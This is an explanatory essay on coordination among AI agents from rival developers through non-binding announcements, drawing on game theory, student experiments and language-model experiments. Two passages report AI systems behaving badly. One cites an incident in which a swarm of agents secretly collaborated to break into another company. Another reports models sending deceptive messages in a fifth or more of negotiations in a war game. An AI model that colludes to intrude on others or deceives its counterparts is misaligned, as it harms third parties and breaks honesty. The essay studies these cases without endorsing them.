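# Coordination among AI agents from rival developers by announcing strategies in advance

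## The problem and how to model it

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that carries out a task for somebody over many steps with little supervision. It may write and test code, book a room or fill a shopping basket. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies compete to build agents, and different people use different ones, so agents from rival developers now meet in ordinary work. What each agent achieves for its user then depends on what the others do. One way for them to coordinate is for each to make an announcement, which is a message sent before anyone acts that states what the agent intends to do. Economists and philosophers studied whether such messages help people long before anyone studied whether they help software. Much of the theory comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others.

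AI agents from different developers can already meet in the same workspace. Slack (2026) has introduced Slack Code, a type of workplace chat channel where people and agents can see each other's work, and where a user can call in Claude, Devin, GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT by name. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, November 2026), a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes two more settings where agents meet. DoorDash lets several people's agents add food to one group cart, and OpenAI's "dots" give each person an agent in a space shared with teammates. In both, each agent acts for its own user, and it is unclear how the agents should act for the group. In the post's tests, groups of agents did worse than a single agent that served everyone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that interactions between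 agents will one day outnumber those that involve a person.

Such a meeting goes well if it reaches a safe joint outcome, meaning a combination of actions that avoids the harm at stake and leaves every agent better off than mutual distrust does. For a group food order with a spending cap, that is an order under the cap that contains what each person needs. The definition fits other cases less neatly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), the paper behind the post of the same name, describes a software team just before a release. Four users each want a repair merged into the shared code, but there are only one or two machines to test the repairs, and not all the repairs can make the deadline. The agent of a user who has to wait may have little to gain from an orderly queue.

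The calculations use a simpler example. Suppose two coding agents from different developers each maintain one half of a program. Both halves use a login component that has a security hole. A new component closes the hole, but it works only if both halves switch. An agent that switches alone breaks its user's half. An agent that distrusts the other can instead keep a private copy of the old component, so its half keeps working but still has the hole. Switching together is the safe joint outcome. Keeping a private copy is the fallback action, which an agent takes when it doesn't trust the others because the worst result of that action is bearable.

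### Three stages

A model of such a meeting has three stages. First, each developer chooses which agent to deploy. Then the agents exchange announcements. Finally, each agent acts without seeing what the other has done.

With two developers, developer 1 picks an agent a₁ from the set A₁ of agents it could deploy, and developer 2 picks a₂ from A₂. Agent 1 sends a message m₁ and agent 2 sends a message m₂. Each agent then chooses an action based on its own message and whatever it received from the other side. What it received may differ from what the other side sent if there was a communication failure, meaning that a message was missing, late, damaged, unread or visible to only some of the agents. The two actions together determine the payoffs u₁ and u₂, which measure how well each side does.

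On this description, an agent amounts to a complete rule for what to announce and what to do after every message it could receive, or after receiving none. Game theorists call such a rule a strategy, and the simplest strategy is a single action. A developer therefore chooses its strategy for all the agent's future meetings when it releases the agent, and how good that choice is depends on what its rivals have released.

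Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, call this earlier contest the agent design game. A player can be any "stakeholder", including a firm that builds an agent on somebody else's model. Each player chooses its agent's model, instructions, tools and training. Its payoff is the value it can expect from the interaction of all the chosen agents, minus the cost of its own agent. To predict the result, Madmon and Tennenholtz look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own.

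Such an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's first example, two parties send agents to bargain over a contract. Each party can deploy a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and party 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which shifts bargaining power in its favor. Under the assumed payoffs, party 1 does better with the cheap model whatever party 2 deploys, and party 2 does better with the cheap model plus the tool whatever party 1 deploys. Each ends up with 3.90. If both had deployed the strong model without the tool, party 1 would have received 3.91 and party 2 would have received 4.23. Party 1's loss is tiny and the payoffs are invented, so the example shows only that an equilibrium can leave both parties worse off, not how often this happens.

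Another of their examples bears directly on announcements. Two parties must choose whether their agents will communicate in free-form language or a structured protocol. If both choose language, party 1 gets 5 and party 2 gets 3. If both choose the protocol, the payoffs are 3 and 5. If the formats differ, the agents cannot interact effectively and each party loses 2. Both matching choices are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each party randomises and picks its own favourite with probability 7/12. The formats then differ a little over half the time (74/144), and the expected joint payoff is 11/6, compared with 8 when the formats match. Developers' choices in the first stage of the model can therefore prevent their agents from interacting effectively in the second.

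Madmon and Tennenholtz also build a design game from data that Shapira and colleagues collected on language models bargaining with one another. Each of the two sides chooses among 13 models, which are now old. The game has a single equilibrium, in which the side that makes the first offer chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other side chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The joint payoff at this equilibrium is about 0.073. A platform that recommended models and paid vouchers to those who followed its advice could have raised it to about 0.095.

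Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a related "preference selection game", in which people choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. Someone can often get better terms by sending a negotiator that puts less weight on reaching a deal. This tactic is less limited with AI agents than with human negotiators, and if everyone uses it, the gains from trade may vanish.

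In all these models, the developer picks its agent's rule from a menu, whereas a real developer picks training data, rewards and instructions, and can't read the resulting rule off the finished system. Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimising. Two developers that wanted their agents to fit together would have to agree on how to train them and then test whether the agents behave as hoped.

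### A stag hunt with numbers

The login example is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice if all others cooperate and the worst if they do not. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. For illustration, each agent gets 10 if both cooperate, 0 if it cooperates alone, and 3 if it takes the fallback action, whatever the other does. In each cell below, agent 1's payoff comes first.

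| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 takes the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 takes the fallback** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A cell is an equilibrium if neither agent would gain by changing its own action alone. When both cooperate, an agent that switches to the fallback drops from 10 to 3, so this is an equilibrium. When both take the fallback, an agent that switches to cooperating drops from 3 to 0, so this is also an equilibrium, though both agents would prefer the first. In the other two cells, the lone cooperator can go from 0 to 3 by taking the fallback, and its partner can go from 3 to 10 by cooperating, so neither cell is an equilibrium.

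An agent should choose which equilibrium to aim for based on what it expects the other agent to do. Let p be the probability it assigns to the other agent cooperating. (Saying that software "trusts" or "believes" something need mean only that its choice depends on a number like p.) Cooperating yields 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 10p. The fallback yields 3, so cooperating is better on average only if 10p > 3, or p > 0.3.

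That threshold is fairly low, so an agent that knows nothing and puts the odds at one half should cooperate. The threshold rises quickly if cooperating alone does real damage. If the 0 becomes a loss of 10, cooperating averages 10p − 10(1 − p), which exceeds 3 only when p is above 0.65. The threshold also rises with the number of agents. With the original payoffs, if ten agents must all cooperate to earn the 10, and each of the other nine does so independently with the same probability, that probability has to exceed about 0.875, because 0.875 to the ninth power is about 0.3.

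An announcement can change p, an agent's estimate of the chance that the other agent will cooperate, but it doesn't change the payoffs. An agent that put p at 0.2 may raise it to 0.6 after receiving the message "I will switch to the new component", and switch as well, provided it has reason to believe the message.

### Four games, and what talk can do in each

Agents also face games other than the stag hunt, and a message that is useful in one game can be worthless in another. The table compares four single-round games with two players. In all four, the announcements are cheap talk, meaning that sending one doesn't affect the payoffs or bind anyone. The payoffs for the battle of the sexes come from the example about communication formats, and the other three sets are illustrations.

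| Game | Payoffs | Equilibria without randomising | What a non-binding announcement can change | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Both cooperate: 10 each. Cooperating alone: 0. Fallback: 3 | Both cooperate, or both take the fallback | It can move the pair from the poor equilibrium to the good one | A believed message lifts p above 0.3, and a sender that expects cooperation in return does best to keep its word |
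| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate: 10 each. Both defect: 3 each. One defects: 12 for the defector, 0 for the other | Both defect | Nothing, if each side cares only about its own payoff | Defecting pays more whatever the other does, and an agent that believes a promise still prefers 12 to 10 |
| Chicken | Both yield: 6 each. One insists: 10 for it, 3 for the one that yields. Both insist: 0 each | One insists and the other yields, either way round | It can settle who yields, if only one agent speaks or both accept a rule of precedence | Yielding is the best reply to an agent that will insist, but every agent wants others to think it will insist, so the claim carries little information |
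| Battle of the sexes | Both choose language: 5 and 3. Both choose the protocol: 3 and 5. Different choices: −2 each | Both choose language, or both choose the protocol | It can settle which format both use | A mismatch hurts both, so neither gains by misleading the other, but each would rather announce its own favourite, and two announcements can clash |

The prisoner's dilemma differs from the other games because the problem does not come from what the agents expect of each other. Each agent has a reason to defect even if it is certain that the other will cooperate. As Torges points out in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an agreement in this game needs somebody to monitor and enforce it, whereas an agreement in a coordination game largely enforces itself, because an agent that breaks it suffers too.

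Timing matters most in the battle of the sexes and in chicken. If one side has visibly made its choice, the other does best to accommodate it, so the first mover gets its preferred outcome. If both announce at once and each names its favourite, the coordination problem remains. Repeating the game may not help either, because, as Torges notes, a player may tolerate a failed round in the hope of getting the other to accept its favourite later.

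An agent can also easily misjudge which game it is in. Changing one payoff in the stag hunt above, so that taking the fallback against a cooperator yields 12 instead of 3, turns it into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the announcement is useless. In the login example, this would happen if an agent could gain an advantage for its user from the other program's breakdown. Agents from rival firms may well disagree about whether this is possible.

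### Announcing an action or a conditional strategy

An agent can announce an action, such as "I will cooperate", or a conditional strategy, such as "I will cooperate if you announce that you will, and otherwise I will take the fallback". In the stag hunt, the conditional strategy is safer for the sender, which no longer risks a payoff of 0 against an agent that openly declines or stays silent. It does not protect the sender against an agent that announces cooperation and then does something else.

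The exact condition in an announcement matters. If both agents announce "I will cooperate if you cooperate", both statements are true whether both cooperate or neither does, so the announcements don't determine which outcome will follow. Each agent also has to choose before it can see whether the other has cooperated. An agent can instead make its cooperation conditional on the other's announcement, which it can check in time. But one agent still has to go first, because two agents that each wait for an unconditional "I will cooperate" will wait forever. The simplest solution is for one agent to announce an action and the other to announce that it will match it. A convention that treats two matching conditional offers as a deal would also work if both developers have built the same convention into their agents.

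A full strategy also specifies what an agent does when no message arrives. One developer might train its agent to read silence as consent, while a rival might train its own to read it as refusal. Copies of the same agent would act alike under either rule. But if these two agents play the stag hunt and both messages are lost, the first cooperates and gets 0, while the second takes the fallback and gets 3.

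In chicken and the battle of the sexes, a conditional strategy such as "I follow whoever announces first" can resolve conflicts that a bare statement of intent can't, because it specifies what the agents should do when they want different outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, announcing such a strategy makes no difference if the sender can go back on it. A commitment helps there, meaning an announcement that the sender cannot break or would lose something by breaking. Software agents can commit in some unusual ways. Hadfield and Koh mention agents that read each other's source code and act on what they find, which can lead to cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

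### Aligned agents can still fail each other

In an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Torges argues that interactions between agents can go badly even if every company aligns its own agent properly. He calls a system aligned if it tries to do what its developer wants, or if it in fact does so. He has far more powerful systems in mind, and failures on the scale of a war, but most of his reasoning does not depend on the scale.

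Torges begins with the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, so in a broad sense both were aligned with human values, yet they came close to it. He thinks cleverer leaders would not have been safe either, because two problems have little to do with cleverness. The first arises when several agreements would each benefit both sides but the sides rank them differently. The sides can't settle on one by reasoning alone, and a system that holds to its own idea of a fair split may reject an offer the other considers fair. The second is that the sides can't observe some things, such as each other's payoffs or resolve. Two sensible systems can start from different estimates of these, so one may think its threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff.

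Separate development makes both problems worse. Training rewards an agent for working well with the partners it meets in training, and nothing prepares it for unfamiliar agents with other habits. Torges compares training to upbringing. He cites a study by Henrich and colleagues of the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Average offers ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies, compared with a usual 42% to 48% among Western university students. There is also some evidence that people from different cultures cooperate less when they play each other, but he calls it weak because distrust of strangers would explain it equally well.

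He also thinks developers cannot leave the matter to the agents. The agents would have to agree on a rule for choosing between agreements, but each rule favours somebody, so they would face the same problem in choosing a rule as in choosing an agreement.

In the stag hunt, agents can't disagree over which good outcome to choose, because there is only one, but differing estimates can still cause problems. Suppose two perfectly aligned agents meet, and the first puts the chance that the other will cooperate at 0.5 while the second puts it at 0.2. The first cooperates and gets 0, and the second takes the fallback and gets 3. Each has done the best it could for its user, given its estimate.

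Torges allows that alignment would suffice only if both systems had identical goals and this were common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Even then, the agents could fail to coordinate. Suppose both care about the sum of the two payoffs. Joint cooperation is then worth 20, one agent cooperating alone is worth 3, and two fallbacks are worth 6. Cooperating is worth 3 + 17p on average and the fallback 6 − 3p, so the trust each agent needs in order to cooperate falls from 0.3 to 0.15, but two fallbacks remain an equilibrium. Since the agents have no conflict of interest, though, one honest message ought to be enough for them to coordinate.

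Torges considers several objections to the argument. He says an agent might refuse an offer even when it knows that disaster will follow, because it may have a standing commitment to refuse unfair offers, and an agent without one accepts anything and is easy to exploit. He grants that the two sides could sometimes fight a little and then resume negotiating, but not after an irrevocable step. He has less to say against the suggestion that capable agents will reason their way to a standard both can accept, replying only that nothing guarantees training will favour that kind of reasoning. The suggestion has some force for language models, since rival developers train them on much the same public text and the models may share more conventions than two systems trained on different data. Torges discusses similarity between systems, and answers that even one training procedure can produce incompatible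 rules from different random starting points. Only experiments with mixed groups can settle whether models from different developers are alike enough to agree on a standard.

Recent events support his general premise better than the particular mechanism. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, warns of the same problem in teams of individually aligned agents that share a goal. But in the foundation's leading example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents secretly worked together to break into another company. Those agents came from one developer, and the harm came from their cooperation. The incident is a reason to doubt that individually safe agents form a safe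 group, but it offers little evidence about rivals that fail to trust each other.

Torges's remedy belongs to the first stage of the model. He argues that developers are better placed to reach an agreement than their agents will be, because they know less. A company that can't tell which arrangement will favour it has little reason to hold out for one, but it can see that conflict would be harmful. The developers are then playing something close to a game of pure coordination, which cheap talk solves easily. They might agree, for example, on a shared training environment where their agents interact before release. Torges is less hopeful about a close race, in which each developer has locked in its design before it sees what the others have chosen.

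## A promise in the stag hunt, and what people do with it

An agent that receives the message "I will cooperate" has to consider whether the sender would have sent it even without intending to cooperate. The game theorists Joseph Farrell and Robert Aumann gave different answers around 1990. Farrell thought that such a non-binding promise could lead the players of a stag hunt to cooperate. Aumann thought that in some stag hunts the listener learns nothing from the promise. Economists have since tested the question in experiments with several hundred students, and the results partly support both views.

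### When a promise is credible

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the two ideas behind the dispute with an example. Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and their town has three equally good restaurants. As they get into separate cars, Susan says she is going to the second one. If she thought Roberto believed her, she would want to go there, because she would expect to find him there. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing, which means that if the listener believes it, the sender wants to keep it. The message is also self-signalling, which means that the sender wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. If Susan were really going to a different restaurant, she wouldn't want Roberto to believe her, because they would miss each other.

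In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is neither self-committing nor self-signalling, because the sender prefers to defect whatever the listener does, and wants the listener to cooperate whatever the sender plans to do. In the stag hunt, the promise is always self-committing, because cooperating is the best reply to a partner that cooperates. Whether it is also self-signalling depends on the sender's payoff from the fallback action when the other side cooperates.

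### Aumann's game

In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, Aumann (1990) based his argument on a stag hunt in which a player who chooses the fallback gets a slightly higher payoff if the other player cooperates than if the other also chooses the fallback.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 takes the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Agent 1 takes the fallback** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

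In Farrell and Rabin's version of the stag hunt, a hunter who goes after rabbits does better when the other hunts the stag, because nobody competes for the rabbits.

Let p again be the probability that the other agent cooperates. Cooperating earns 9p on average, and the fallback earns 8p + 7(1 − p), which is 7 + p. Cooperating is better only if 9p > 7 + p, or p > 7/8, so an agent that is 80% sure its partner will cooperate should still take the fallback.

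A sender that has already decided on the fallback gets 7 if the listener also takes the fallback and 8 if the listener cooperates, so it gains 1 if the listener believes a false promise. A sender that means to cooperate gains 9 if the listener believes it, since it gets 9 instead of 0. Both kinds of sender will therefore promise to cooperate, and a listener that put p at one half before the message has no reason to raise it afterwards. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

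This objection doesn't apply to the original login example. There the fallback pays 3 whatever the other agent does, so an agent that plans to take it neither gains nor loses by making a false promise. The promise is therefore informative only if agents tell the truth when lying wouldn't change their payoff.

Aumann's objection applies again if one agent's user would profit even slightly from the breakdown of the other's program. Suppose the fallback yields x against a cooperator and still 3 against another fallback. For any x between 3 and 10, the game is still a stag hunt, but the promise is no longer self-signalling. The minimum probability of the other agent cooperating that makes cooperation worthwhile also rises, to 3/(13 − x), which is 0.75 when x is 9.

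### Farrell's answer, and the listener who ignores everything

Farrell already knew the argument in 1988. In a passage that Charness quotes, he found Aumann's criticism "compelling" if the sender chooses its action before its message, but thought matters were "rather unclear" if the message comes first.

Suppose a sender that has not yet decided what to do promises to cooperate and expects the listener to believe it. It will then get 9 if it keeps its word and 8 if it doesn't, so it keeps its word. A listener that follows this reasoning has grounds to believe the promise, but the reasoning is circular because it assumes that the sender expects to be believed. The sender should cooperate only if it is more than 7/8 sure that the listener will, and a listener that doubts the sender is that sure should take the fallback. Both trust and suspicion are self-sustaining in this game, which is why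 Charness calls both men's views internally consistent.

By 1996, Farrell and his co-author Matthew Rabin granted the force of Aumann's argument but still suspected that talk would "do a good deal" to get the hunters to choose the stag. They compare this to one of two competing firms proposing that both cut output to raise prices. Each firm would like its rival to accept even if it plans to cheat, so the proposal is not self-signalling, and on Aumann's reasoning it should be harmless. Competition law nevertheless discourages such conversations, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments generally support the law.

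Another difficulty affects all cheap talk, even when the promise is both self-committing and self-signalling. If the listener ignores every message, the sender may as well send messages at random. If the messages are random, the listener is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and one exists in every game with cheap talk. In some games it is the only kind of equilibrium. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* give the example of a game in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

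There are also equilibria in which the players use a strange code, so that "I will take the fallback" means "I will cooperate", because the mathematics doesn't favour the ordinary meaning of a word. Farrell and Rabin reply that people who share a language don't behave like this. Listeners start from the usual meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, listeners always understand a message, though they may not believe it. Farrell and Rabin call this the rich-language assumption, and it concerns the players rather than following from the theory.

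### Experiments with pairs

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, compared one-way messages, in which only one player announces an intention, with two-way messages, in which both do. In one of their games, a stag hunt, each player earned 1,000 points if both cooperated and nothing for cooperating alone. A player who didn't cooperate earned 800 points whatever the other did, so cooperating made sense only if the other player was more than 80% likely to cooperate. According to Charness, in the last 11 of 22 rounds both players cooperated 0% of the time without messages, 53% with one-way messages and 90% with two-way messages.

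Aumann's objection does not apply to this game, so something else must explain the weak result for one-way messages. Charness later ran the one-way version again. In 20 of 120 cases the sender announced the fallback, and both players almost always chose it. When the sender promised to cooperate, both players cooperated 86% of the time. These figures suggest that some senders doubted a promise would persuade the listener. A one-way message also gives the sender no reassurance in return.

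Two-way messages are not better than one-way messages in every game, however. Cooper and colleagues also tested games with what they call a cooperative strategy, in which one-way messages helped but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling (2009) use a theoretical model of inexperienced players who think only a limited number of steps ahead about one another. They find that two-way messages improve on one-way messages in some games and do harm in others.

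Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton designed an experiment to test Aumann's objection directly. Their 1997 working paper, *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, published in a journal in 2001, compared Cooper's game with one of Aumann's type. In the Aumann-type game, joint cooperation still paid 1,000, but the fallback paid 900 against a cooperator and 700 otherwise. The main experiment had 160 participants at the University of Manchester, who each played ten rounds on a computer with a different partner each time. In half the sessions, before choosing, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose" and then saw each other's announcement.

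Without messages, people played the two games similarly and mostly chose the fallback. With messages, they also made similar announcements in both games, and more than 80% of these were promises to cooperate. When both players promised to cooperate, both kept their word on 137 of 148 occasions (93%) in the game with the fixed fallback, but on only 32 of 130 (25%) in the game of Aumann's type. In that second game, messages also raised the share of mismatches, in which only one player cooperated, from 27% to 47%.

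The comparison is imperfect because the game of Aumann's type also requires slightly more trust (a probability above 7/8 rather than 0.8), but such a small difference can hardly explain the fall from 93% to 25%.

Clark and colleagues also tried a third game, in which a player who took the fallback earned more if the partner took it too. This gave senders a reason to be truthful, and cooperating was worthwhile if the partner's probability of cooperating was above only 0.75. Even so, only about half the announcements were promises to cooperate, and most pairs ended at the fallback. Joint fallback paid 900, and Clark and colleagues suspect that the extra 100 for joint cooperation was too little to tempt people. A believable announcement can still lead to the worse equilibrium, because the sender may announce the fallback.

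Charness got a very different result with 252 people in Barcelona. One player in each pair marked a slip that read "I intend to play" A or B, and then both players chose. His three stag hunts were all of Aumann's type, and one had exactly Aumann's payoffs, multiplied by ten. Senders promised to cooperate in 315 of 330 cases, and both players cooperated after 282 of those promises (89.5%). Making it costlier to cooperate alone hardly affected this. Without messages, both players cooperated only 16% of the time.

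Charness then tested Farrell's point about timing by having senders record their own choice before they filled in the slip, which everyone knew. Senders still promised to cooperate 82% of the time, but they had chosen to cooperate in only 84 of those 147 cases (57%), and joint cooperation fell to 38%. Of the six groups that played this version, two cooperated almost throughout, two soon gave up on cooperation, and two were still mixed at the end. When Charness counted each group as a single observation, he could not distinguish these results from those without messages.

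The table sets the stag hunts side by side. "Rises" means that the fallback pays more against a cooperator, as in Aumann's game.

| Experiment | Fallback payoff | Who announces | Both cooperate, no messages | Both cooperate, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | Fixed | One player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Fixed | Both | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | Fixed | Both | 2% | 70% |
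| Clark and colleagues | Rises | Both | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | Rises | One player, before choosing | 16% | 86% |
| Charness | Rises | One player, after choosing | 16% | 38% |
| Charness, with Clark's payoffs | Rises | One player, before choosing | Not run | 84% |

### Why Manchester and Barcelona differ

Payoffs cannot explain the gap between the two cities. When Charness used the Manchester payoffs with his own procedure, both players cooperated 84% of the time, compared with 18.5% in Manchester. He suggests several other causes without settling on one.

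One possible explanation is that two simultaneous messages are harder to interpret than one. This may explain what happened after conflicting announcements, but in Manchester most pairs failed even when both players had promised to cooperate. Another possible explanation is that people take a handwritten slip more seriously than a keystroke. Charness ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same slips to see whether people felt bound by what they had written. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases and kept 7 of those promises, so writing a promise by hand was not enough to bind them. It could still have made the difference in a game where the temptation to cheat is small.

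Charness's remaining suggestion, that the two groups of students expected different things of each other, fits the numbers best. With Aumann's payoffs, the Barcelona senders kept 79 of 89 promises, or 89%, just above the 7/8 at which believing a promise becomes the better choice. In Manchester, a player who had exchanged promises with a partner had about a 50% chance that the partner would cooperate. At that rate, cooperating earned about 500 points on average and the fallback about 800. Listeners in both cities therefore judged their partners correctly on average. Charness also shuffled his players within groups of six for ten rounds, so the same people met repeatedly without knowing it. This could let a habit of keeping promises spread more easily than among strangers who never met twice.

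Aumann was right that a promise that is not self-signalling is fragile, as the two games in Manchester show. But the Barcelona results contradict the stronger claim that such a promise cannot affect what people do. Even in Manchester, messages raised cooperation a little.

### Groups of nine

Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, moved from pairs to groups of nine, who played the same game for eight rounds. Each person chose an effort from 1 to 7. In the Minimum game, a person's earnings in dollars were 0.60, plus 0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 0.10 times the person's own effort. Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned only $0.10. In the Median game, earnings depended on the middle effort instead, so one low choice reduced them much less.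 In sessions with messages, everyone first announced a number and then saw how many people had announced each one.

Announcements in the Minimum game have the weakness Aumann described. A player who plans to choose 4 loses nothing if the others choose 7, so has no reason to avoid announcing 7. In the Median game, exaggerating can backfire, because a player who chooses 4 earns less if the median rises to 7.

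Messages helped in both games. Blume and Ortmann counted a session as successful if at least five of the nine people chose 7 at the end. In the Median game, 7 of 8 sessions with messages succeeded, compared with 2 of 8 without. In the Minimum game, 6 of 8 sessions with messages succeeded, compared with none of 4 without. With so few sessions, the evidence is weaker for the Minimum game, where the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

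In the Minimum game, about 80% of people chose 7 in the first round with or without messages, so the messages did not work by changing people's first choice. Without messages, somebody chose the lowest effort in three of the four sessions, and the others quickly lowered theirs. With messages, most groups kept their efforts high from round to round.

Two groups still failed, with one ending up at the lowest effort and the other settling around 4 and 5. In these groups, many people announced 7 and then chose less, while some announced the safe choice and took it. In one session with messages, people earned an average of $3.90 over the eight rounds, less than in any session without messages.

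In the first round of the Minimum game, 86% of the people who announced 7 then chose it. But if nine people each independently keep their word with that probability, all nine do so only about a quarter of the time. Blume and Ortmann found that the full benefit of messages appeared only when the game was repeated, perhaps because people used the messages to negotiate. Half the players changed their announcement at least once. Agents that meet only once, as in the three-stage model, have no later rounds in which to negotiate.

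### What might carry over to software agents

These results may not hold for agents built on language models. People likely succeed partly because they are averse to lying and share a language, but it is only a hypothesis that either reason applies to such agents.

Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to doubt each other less, than game theory suggests they should. Even a mild dislike of lying would make the promise in Aumann's game self-signalling. If a false promise lowers the sender's payoff by c, a sender that plans to take the fallback gets 8 − c by deceiving the listener and 7 by being honest, so it prefers to be honest when c is above 1.

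The dislike has limits. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, where cheating a cooperator raised a player's payoff from 90 to 120, senders broke nine promises in ten. The experiment on timing also suggests that honesty is not the whole explanation. In the version where senders chose before they made their promises, 43% of the promises were false, even though lying about a choice already made is a plainer lie than a change of mind.

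Any aversion an agent has to lying comes from its training, and rival developers may train for different things. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people and language models played a war game in which they could make non-binding deals. People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the models 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The models' recorded reasoning suggests that they sent a deceptive message in about a fifth of their negotiations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7% of its agreements, more than the average model, but it also deceived more often, in 31.2% of its negotiations. Only one player could win the game, so players had far more reason to cheat than they would in a stag hunt.

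People seem to extend their own habits to software. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A chat before each series of rounds raised people's cooperation with the model from 49% to 84% of rounds. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when their partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. The experiment is mainly evidence about people. The model opened with cooperation in at least nine of ten series under every condition, so the results don't show whether it would keep a promise it had reason to break.

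Shared language seems the safer of the two hypotheses because rival models have so much training text in common. Two models will probably both take "I will switch to the new component" in its ordinary sense. The students in Manchester and Barcelona also understood their partners' promises, but they differed in how much they relied on them. Agents from rival developers could differ in the same way, and then the more trusting agent would sometimes cooperate alone.

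## Experiments in which messages helped language models cooperate

Researchers have tested language models in the same kinds of games that economists gave to students. In three of these experiments, the models cooperated more when they could send each other messages. But the gains varied widely between models, and some gains appeared before any agent had read a message.

### Play without messages

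In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured what models do when they can't communicate. The researchers had GPT-5.1 write 1,535 short scenarios based on the risks that involve several parties in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks. Each scenario has the structure of one of six two-player games. In one prisoner's dilemma, for example, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. A model reads each scenario once from each side, and its two answers together determine the outcome, so in effect it plays a single round against itself.

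Across 15 models, the two answers produced the highest possible total payoff in 61% of scenarios. The rate was 80% in games of pure coordination, 77% in chicken, 57% in the stag hunt, and 47% in both the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. In the stag hunt, the rate was 85% for Gemini 3 Flash, 70% for Claude Opus 4.5, 31% for GPT-5.2, and 20% for Grok 4.1 Fast, compared with 25% for two players who each toss a coin to decide whether to cooperate. More capable models did not reliably do better.

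A model that plays against itself has a partner with the same habits. When Cobben and colleagues combined the answers of different models, the average fell by 6 points, and the most cooperative models took most of the loss. One would expect this if a trusting agent sometimes cooperates with a wary one that does not cooperate in return.

### One word before the hunt

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) ran a four-player stag hunt with the same payoffs as the login example: 10 each if all four hunt the stag, 3 for hunting a hare, and 0 for hunting the stag when any other player doesn't. The players were four open models from different developers: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. In one version, each agent first broadcast a single non-binding word of its choice to the group.

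The four models never cooperated without messages, but their cooperation rate was 96.7% when each could send one word. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested groups made up of two pairs of models, each pair from one family. These groups cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% of the time with them.

Caution makes sense in this game when players can't communicate, because cooperating takes more trust as the number of players rises. With four players, hunting the stag is the better choice only if each of the others will hunt it with a probability above about 0.67. A cooperation rate of 0% therefore doesn't mean that the models misunderstood the game.

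In cooperative rounds, 73% of messages were the word "stag". Some agents tried "together", "cooperate" or "hunt", which worked less well. Madmoun and Lahlou think this is because these words don't name the action. "Hunt" is especially unhelpful because it appears in both actions, "Hunt Stag" and "Hunt Hare".

As in the login example, an agent had nothing to gain by lying. The result suggests that models from different developers can understand one another's announcements and will act on them when nobody has a reason to deceive. It doesn't show how they treat messages from an agent that would gain by deceiving them. Later work has added a lying agent to the same game.

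Madmoun and Lahlou call the experiment a pilot and don't state how many groups played. They describe a game of three rounds, which fits the perfect score of 30 points per agent, but they told the agents in the prompt that there would be ten. An agent that expects ten rounds has more reason to risk an early loss for the sake of later cooperation.

The two versions of the prompt also contained different instructions. Madmoun and Lahlou told agents that could send a word to choose one that would help them coordinate with the others. After the words arrived, the researchers asked these agents whether the words signalled an intent to cooperate or might be a trick. Agents that couldn't send messages were not told to coordinate, but were asked to consider the risk that coordination would fail. Some of the jump from 0% to 96.7% may come from these instructions. To find out how much, one would have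 to give the instruction to coordinate to agents that couldn't send messages.

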